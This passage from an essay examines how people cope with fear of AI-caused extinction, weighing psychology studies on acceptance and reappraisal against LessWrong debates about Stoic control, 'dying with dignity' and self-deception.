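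Acceptance, which in these studies means letting yourself feel upset without trying to get rid of the feeling, did better. In the larger diary study, it had no significant link with motivation and was associated with slightly better psychological well-being. In a later experiment with 1,277 people, reappraisal, distraction and acceptance all reduced negative emotion, though acceptance didn't significantly reduce worry. Acceptance had the smallest indirect effect on motivation. In its account of the research, the University of Toronto Scarborough suggests acceptance as a way to protect mental health without giving up on action.

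Epictetus's approach of telling yourself that a disaster wouldn't really be bad is a drastic form of reappraisal. Among the forum writers, Duleba's practice of letting grief rise and pass is much closer to acceptance. If calming down does have a downside, it should mainly affect people who follow the original Stoic approach.

Research on climate change has produced a similar split between correlations and experiments. *How to Deal With Negative Climate Emotions?* (Hennemann, Schröder and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2023 experiment by Wenzel and colleagues on the decline of bumblebees. People who reappraised the threat felt less fear and guilt and more hope than a control group, and the groups didn't differ significantly in what they did about it. Yet the people who were best at reappraisal were less likely to act. In their own experiment, Hennemann and colleagues showed climate images to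 274 people, including 75 activists. Reappraisal worked equally well for activists and everyone else, though activists found it took more effort. People's success at reappraisal was not significantly linked to how much they said they did for the environment.

*Identifying coping strategies that regulate negative climate emotions without reducing pro-environmental behavior* (Dreissigacker, Michal and colleagues, 2026) reports a newer experiment with less favorable results for acceptance. In it, 313 people watched an upsetting film and were randomly assigned to accept their feelings, distract themselves or use meaning-focused coping, which involves finding purpose or grounds for hope in a bad situation. Everyone was then offered a task in which helping the environment took real time and effort. People in the meaning-focused group were more likely to do it than people in either of the other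 groups. Because the experiment compared only these three ways of coping, it doesn't show that acceptance is worse than doing nothing about one's feelings, but it does suggest that frightened people need a reason to act as well as permission to feel bad.

It also matters which feeling acceptance removes. Saalwirth (2026), in *Motivated by worry, burdened by hopelessness*, surveyed 339 and then 313 people in Germany. Those who worried more about the environment did more for it, and their well-being was no lower. Hopeless people were less satisfied with their lives and did no more for the environment than others. *Examining the relationship between climate concern, climate anxiety and climate action* likewise found more activism among anxious people in Britain, while *Hope and Fear*, a survey of students in Northern California, found that activism rose with both positive and negative feelings.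 These surveys can't show causation, and acting may also affect how people feel. In experiments reported in *A glimmer of hope* (Zeier, Lange and colleagues, 2025), doing something for the environment made people feel better after they had faced a threat to it.

People can also give up some actions without giving up the cause. *Adaptive Regulation of Effort*, a University of Manitoba thesis, examines "secondary control", or adjusting yourself when you can't change the world. It concludes that secondary control helps people who feel hopeless about climate change stay committed while they drop the actions that demand too much of them. Someone who saw only the dropped actions might mistake this for complacency.

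These findings apply best to public campaigning about AI, which uses the same protests, donations and calls to representatives. They apply less well to technical research, where a frightened person may work long hours on a bad idea. The studies lasted from minutes to a couple of months, but a career in AI safety may last for years, and burnout over that time could easily outweigh a drop of 0.02 points in daily motivation. None of the studies tested the dichotomy of control or recruited people because they feared AI.

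The evidence gives the policy worker waiting for Thursday's vote a weak reason not to spend Wednesday persuading herself that defeat wouldn't matter, but almost no reason to think she will make fewer calls if she admits she is scared.

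## Does the advice help, and is it honest?

Someone who persuades herself that defeat wouldn't matter may also be fooling herself. Logan Strohl, who is married to Duncan Sabien, made this objection in the top comment on Sabien's essay about being okay. Strohl was glad Sabien was okay and didn't want to undermine whatever kept him healthy, but found the essay "pretty self deceptive", or at least not firmly enough opposed to self-deception. Strohl objected mainly to the idea of choosing a new victory condition.

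### The princess and the brewer's widow

The comment referred to Strohl's earlier essay *When Your Left Arm Becomes A Chicken* (2016), about what people do when they find they can't have what they want most. As a college student, Strohl had earned an A on every piece of graded work, giving up sleep, leisure and friends to do it. Then Strohl got a C on the first logic test. Strohl thought of dropping the class, wondered whether logic counted as maths, and after a couple of days decided that grades weren't so important. That attitude was probably healthier, but Strohl reached it through being unable to believe that a central goal was out of reach, rather than by weighing grades against sleep.

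Strohl then retells a story from the Danish philosopher Søren Kierkegaard, in which three men love a princess who will never love them back. The "aesthete" decides that his love was foolish and that the rich brewer's widow is just as good a match. The "knight of faith" keeps loving her and believes both that he can't have her and that he will. The "knight of infinite resignation" loves the princess as much as ever and knows his love is hopeless.

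Strohl rules out the knight of faith because a person who believes contradictions can't predict anything. The aesthete's rule has no stopping point. If he should prefer the widow because she is available, he should prefer dirt when she turns him down. Strohl finds the extreme case in the *Zhuangzi*, a Daoist classic, where a man deformed by illness says that if his left arm becomes a rooster, he will use it to announce the dawn. People who adapted that well would also be content with an asteroid on its way to kill all life on Earth.

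The knight of infinite resignation, who keeps a wish that can never come true, at first bothered Strohl too, because nobody designing a person from scratch would include such a wish. Strohl retracted this objection in a later edit to the essay, writing "I think I'm actually just wrong here", and argued instead that people should be ready to become such knights. Anyone who can't believe they are doomed, on this view, will also resist believing they are in danger while they can still act.

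One reader of the essay thought people should either satisfy a desire or change it, whichever is easier. The desire not to starve is easy to satisfy and hard to change, while the desire for the princess is the reverse. The reader ended by quoting the Serenity Prayer. The rule is sensible in the princess's case, but it doesn't help a parent who wants her children to live, because she can neither guarantee that nor stop wanting it.

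### Sabien's reply

Sabien didn't want to be the aesthete either. He called giving up on the princess "the opposite of Aliveness". He said he still thinks hard-to-get things are good, and considers his chances of getting them only when he decides what to work on. For example, he would still love to have his twelve-year-old body back, with telekinesis. If his arm turned into a rooster, he would try to find some contentment, but would stay angry about it and plan to do something about it one day.

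Sabien also quoted Strohl's line about being wrong and offered a slightly different account, which he copied into a postscript to *A Way To Be Okay*. In this account, people have deeper values behind their particular ones. When a particular value becomes impossible to satisfy, he looks for another way to satisfy the deeper one. A man who can't have children might become a teacher. Sabien conceded that this was "perhaps a critical piece of the puzzle" that his essay had left out, and that he hadn't worked out how to connect it.

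The reply suits ordinary disappointments better than extinction, which would also end the teacher's career. The teacher could still pursue the deeper value in the years before extinction, and Sabien didn't promise more than that.

His essay did invite the objection, because in it he tells readers that they can decide to "shift what they're caring about", which is exactly what the aesthete does. But the victory condition he recommends for AI changes only what he judges himself by. One test of the difference is what a person would do if the lost thing became available again. The aesthete would stay with the widow, having decided that she was just as good, whereas Sabien would take human survival at once. The charge of self-deception therefore doesn't apply to him, though it might to a reader who took his advice to middle-school children literally.

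### Dying with dignity

Yudkowsky's "Death with Dignity" post of April 2022 started a similar dispute. In *A collection of approaches to confronting doom, and my thoughts on them*, Ruby interprets Yudkowsky as wanting to stop people from losing motivation over a goal they couldn't reach, giving up while there was useful work to do, or retreating into fantasies in which things were less bad. Yudkowsky's solution was to give them an attainable goal, dying in a less embarrassing way.

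Yudkowsky measured dignity by the log odds of humanity's survival. If the probability of survival is *p*, the odds are *p*/(1 − *p*), and on a log scale every doubling of the odds adds the same amount of dignity. Raising the chance of survival from 1% to 2% therefore adds about as much dignity as raising it from 50% to 67%, although the second increase is about 17 times as large in percentage points. This makes small gains feel worthwhile to people with a very high p(doom). A higher chance of survival still always means more dignity, so the measure doesn't change which outcome is better. Ruby accepts the approach, though he thinks Yudkowsky should have given this definition much earlier so that nobody thought he was telling people to give up.

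Jeffrey Ladish replied with a post urging people to "play to your outs" instead. In card games, outs are the cards that could still win you the game. Ruby reports that Ladish agreed with Yudkowsky about strategy and objected only to the mindset. Ruby worries that looking for outs pushes people towards complete plans for victory, however far-fetched. A reviewer of Ruby's post gave the example of a player who relies on a 10% chance followed by an independent 30% chance, for a combined chance of 3%. Partial steps such as talking to governments don't look like outs, but they may still help. Ruby also doubts that many people can stay motivated by success they think is very unlikely. He says that those who manage it by trying to play their outs as well as possible are in fact pursuing dignity.

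The LessWrong user TurnTrout objected more strongly. He pictured his mother trapped in a vault and said that looking for dignified plans is different from looking for plans that get her out. Ancient critics made a similar complaint about Cato's archer. Ruby answers that the two searches differ only for people who are bad at making dignified plans. He is right on Yudkowsky's definition, but TurnTrout's warning is still useful because "dignity" also has an ordinary meaning, and someone who sets out to be dignified may well choose the plan that looks respectable. Ruby also thinks TurnTrout's call to be valiant sounds like denial, and suggests that people who want to defy the odds first sit with their estimates for a while.

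### Accepting the feelings

In *A Slow Guide to Confronting Doom*, Ruby describes his own approach, which he adapted from acceptance and commitment therapy and related therapies. Acceptance and commitment therapy teaches people to make room for painful feelings while acting on what they value. Ruby accepts his own distress, in the sense that he can tolerate it and doesn't have to spend all his energy getting rid of it. He is explicit that he doesn't accept reality, writing "reality sucks, let's change it".

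He allows himself to change a feeling by making his beliefs more accurate, by improving the situation, or by remembering what is good alongside what is bad. He rules out believing something false because it is comforting, or distracting himself so much that he might as well not believe the truth, though he thinks it is fine to put the subject aside for a picnic.

Being honest in this sense also means not exaggerating the danger. Ruby notices a temptation to raise his p(doom), because being sure of something terrible can be easier than being unsure, and bad news hurts less when you have no hope left. He thinks things might still go well through luck and wonders whether the chance is 3% or 5%. Rounding that chance down to zero for peace of mind is as much self-deception as rounding it up out of optimism.

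The second half of the approach is to pursue whatever value is still available. Ruby recalls reading about a man who couldn't afford to travel and ate at foreign restaurants in his own city instead. The man could easily be mistaken for the aesthete, but he still wanted to travel.

Ruby himself points out that if you accept a feeling in order to make it go away, you are still fighting it, though he finds that this sometimes works.

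Suppose a father of a two-year-old girl thinks there is an 80% chance that AI will kill everyone within ten years. Real parents have been in a similar position. Sabien wrote that he would quite likely die before his child's twelfth birthday, and Ruby, who had recently become a parent, didn't know whether his daughter would have an adolescence.

Suppose first that the father accepts the facts by making peace with the outcome. He tells himself that ten years is a decent run and that everyone dies, and he sleeps better. But when a friend asks him to help with a campaign for safety rules, he doesn't welcome the request, because it brings back a hope he has worked hard to put away. He may also stop paying into his daughter's college fund, although he puts the chance that she will need it at one in five.

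If he accepts his feelings instead, he cries in the car after dropping her at nursery, then drives to work. He keeps up the college fund and rings his representative at lunch. He also tries to give her a good childhood, as Ruby's wife promised their daughter in a letter. On many days he feels worse than if he had made peace with the outcome. Chrysippus's rule also supports this version, since the father doesn't know what will happen. If he learned for certain that nothing could be done, his daughter would lose nothing if he made peace with the facts.

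Both versions of the father have to *believe* the facts, including that he probably can't save her. "Acceptance" can mean believing something or being at peace with it, and much of the argument on LessWrong comes from confusing the two. One commenter under Sabien's essay couldn't see how to accept a bad thing without losing the ability to be upset by it, since being upset is part of recognising that it is bad. That is a real problem for being at peace with the facts, but someone who accepts their feelings is still upset.

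### People for whom it didn't work

A reader who posted the same comment under both Sabien's essay and *Another Way to Be Okay* agreed with much of the advice. The reader said that letting go of control and trying to enjoy the present was probably the best course, and that it would take practice, but added, "With these things in mind, I am still not okay." The reader craved ignorance, envied their wife, who had never heard of any of this, resented AI researchers and certain founders of MIRI, and thought it was time to leave LessWrong for good. Someone replied that the reader should do whatever self-care required, and hoped the reader could talk to someone who already knew about the danger and wouldn't be harmed by the conversation.

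Someone else had been grieving for two years, deliberately and intensively for the first few months, until they ran out of energy, and then now and then when it felt right. A friend told them about once mourning an entire life plan so thoroughly that no longing for it remained, and said that the end of the world didn't feel like that yet. The commenter realised that, after two years of trying, it didn't feel that way to them either. Company had noticeably helped, both at two small solstice gatherings in the woods with about ten people and in one long talk with a friend. Another person replied that it had taken them about three years, but that half the progress came within a month or two of tackling it deliberately.

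These reports can't show how often the advice fails, because people with no complaint have less reason to comment. Another reader of Duleba's essay thanked her and still returns to it periodically. But the first reader understood and agreed with the advice, so at least some people need more than a better explanation.

In *Eliezer's Unteachable Methods of Sanity*, Yudkowsky likewise predicts that almost nobody will be able to copy his methods, of which he describes three. As an author, he finds going mad at the end of the world a boring cliché and declines to write himself that way. He also refuses to make the end of the world a story about himself. Finally, he decides to stay sane, which he does by not rehearsing any expectation that he will crack.

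Yudkowsky explicitly denies that the last method is the kind of self-deception that worried Strohl, though it sounds like it. He compares it to getting out of bed by picturing himself doing so and letting the picture turn into movement. The picture feels like a prediction, but he treats it as a plan and doesn't raise his estimate of how likely he is to get up. He has a similar trick for not falling apart, but he doesn't claim to have stopped himself from suffering, which he thinks may be as direct as the pain of touching a hot stove. He adds that a shortage of a neurotransmitter may need medication rather than clearer thinking.

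A commenter objected that the hard part is knowing what a sane response would be, especially for people whose sense of meaning depended on leaving a mark on a lasting world. The reply offered a base plan, "Stay still, die quietly", to use until they thought of a better one. That plan is unlikely to comfort anyone. But Raymond Arnold, who had asked Yudkowsky to write the post, said that versions of "have you considered just... not doing that?" had helped him be less melodramatic. So the methods worked for at least one person, though he already knew Yudkowsky's thinking well.

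### What a therapist adds

The psychotherapist Tim LeBon has written a book on Stoicism and has treated readers of 80,000 Hours, an organisation that advises people on careers that do a lot of good. In its interview with him, he recommends the Stoic approach to control and denies that it means a "stiff upper lip or quietism". If you are stuck in traffic, you can't change that now, but you can tell the people waiting for you that you'll be late, set off earlier next time, or campaign for better transport. His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, admitted that being upset in such moments feels useful even when it achieves nothing, as if staying calm would be negligent.

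LeBon says Stoicism is closely related to cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), which helps people test and change the thoughts and habits that keep them distressed. His account of CBT suggests why agreeing with the advice may not be enough. A patient with obsessive-compulsive disorder may see in theory that she doesn't need to keep washing her hands, but she gets better by muddying them, washing once and tolerating the discomfort. Ruby recommends the same treatment, exposure and response prevention, for people who can't stop thinking about doom.

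The interview was about perfectionism among people who want to do good, not fear of AI, but it shows a risk in Sabien's standard of doing your best. A perfectionist doesn't adjust her standards to her circumstances, and one failure is enough to make her feel worthless. She then broods, works less well and feels more ashamed. Sabien means "best" to depend on circumstances, but a perfectionist may not take it that way. LeBon would have her test a looser standard, for example by sending an email with a deliberate spelling mistake and seeing whether anyone minds. One of his clients tried this and nobody seemed to notice. An AI safety researcher might do something similar by sharing a rough draft on Friday and taking the weekend off.

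### Stoicism and the stiff upper lip

*Stoicism*, a LessWrong post subtitled "Cautionary Advice", is by someone who has long had a stoic outlook and thinks it has done more good than harm. The post warns that colleagues may take a person's calm after a mistake to mean that they don't care. Calm can also make people careless, because regret is a stronger deterrent than a sensible argument they made to themselves months ago. If they draw the same lesson from the same mistake again, the calm isn't working. Too much calm also leaves people without the motivation to fix problems they could fix.

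A commenter objected that the post describes a folk version of Stoicism, and the writer largely agreed. The folk version treats emotion as something to hide or suppress. Epictetus wanted people to correct the judgement that produces the emotion, which would leave nothing to suppress. But he also disapproved of showing distress. Another commenter quoted the passage of the *Enchiridion* that allows a Stoic to console a grieving friend in words but not to "moan inwardly". A beginner who tries to obey that line while still believing that the loss is terrible will suppress grief, whatever Epictetus intended.

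*Misunderstood Stoicism* (Karl et al., 2022) reported that people who endorsed stoic ideology, the folk version of Stoicism, tended to have lower well-being. The questionnaire used in such research asks about attitudes such as keeping your troubles to yourself and avoiding strong feelings, so the result is weak evidence about people who practise what Epictetus taught. It is also a correlation, and unhappy people may be drawn to stoic attitudes.

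Training in actual Stoic exercises looks more promising. MacLellan and Derakshan (2021) taught them to people who worry a lot, and reported that these people ruminated less and felt more confident in their ability to cope. This is the most direct evidence that the exercises can help anxious people, but worriers mostly have ordinary worries, many of which turn out to be exaggerated. Someone whose fear is well founded may get less relief from examining it.

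The study most relevant to the dichotomy, by Troy and colleagues (2013), measured how good people were at reappraisal. Those who were better at it were less depressed if they were under stress they couldn't control, but more depressed if their stress was controllable, perhaps because they made themselves feel better about problems they should have been solving. This too was a correlation, but it fits the popular advice to sort problems before deciding whether to make peace with them.

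None of these three studies recruited people distressed about AI. AI risk is also awkward to sort into what a person can and can't control, because one person can affect it a little. The father in the example can reasonably reappraise the traffic on the way to nursery, but he would do better not to try to change his judgement of extinction and to look for company instead, as the person who had been grieving for two years did.
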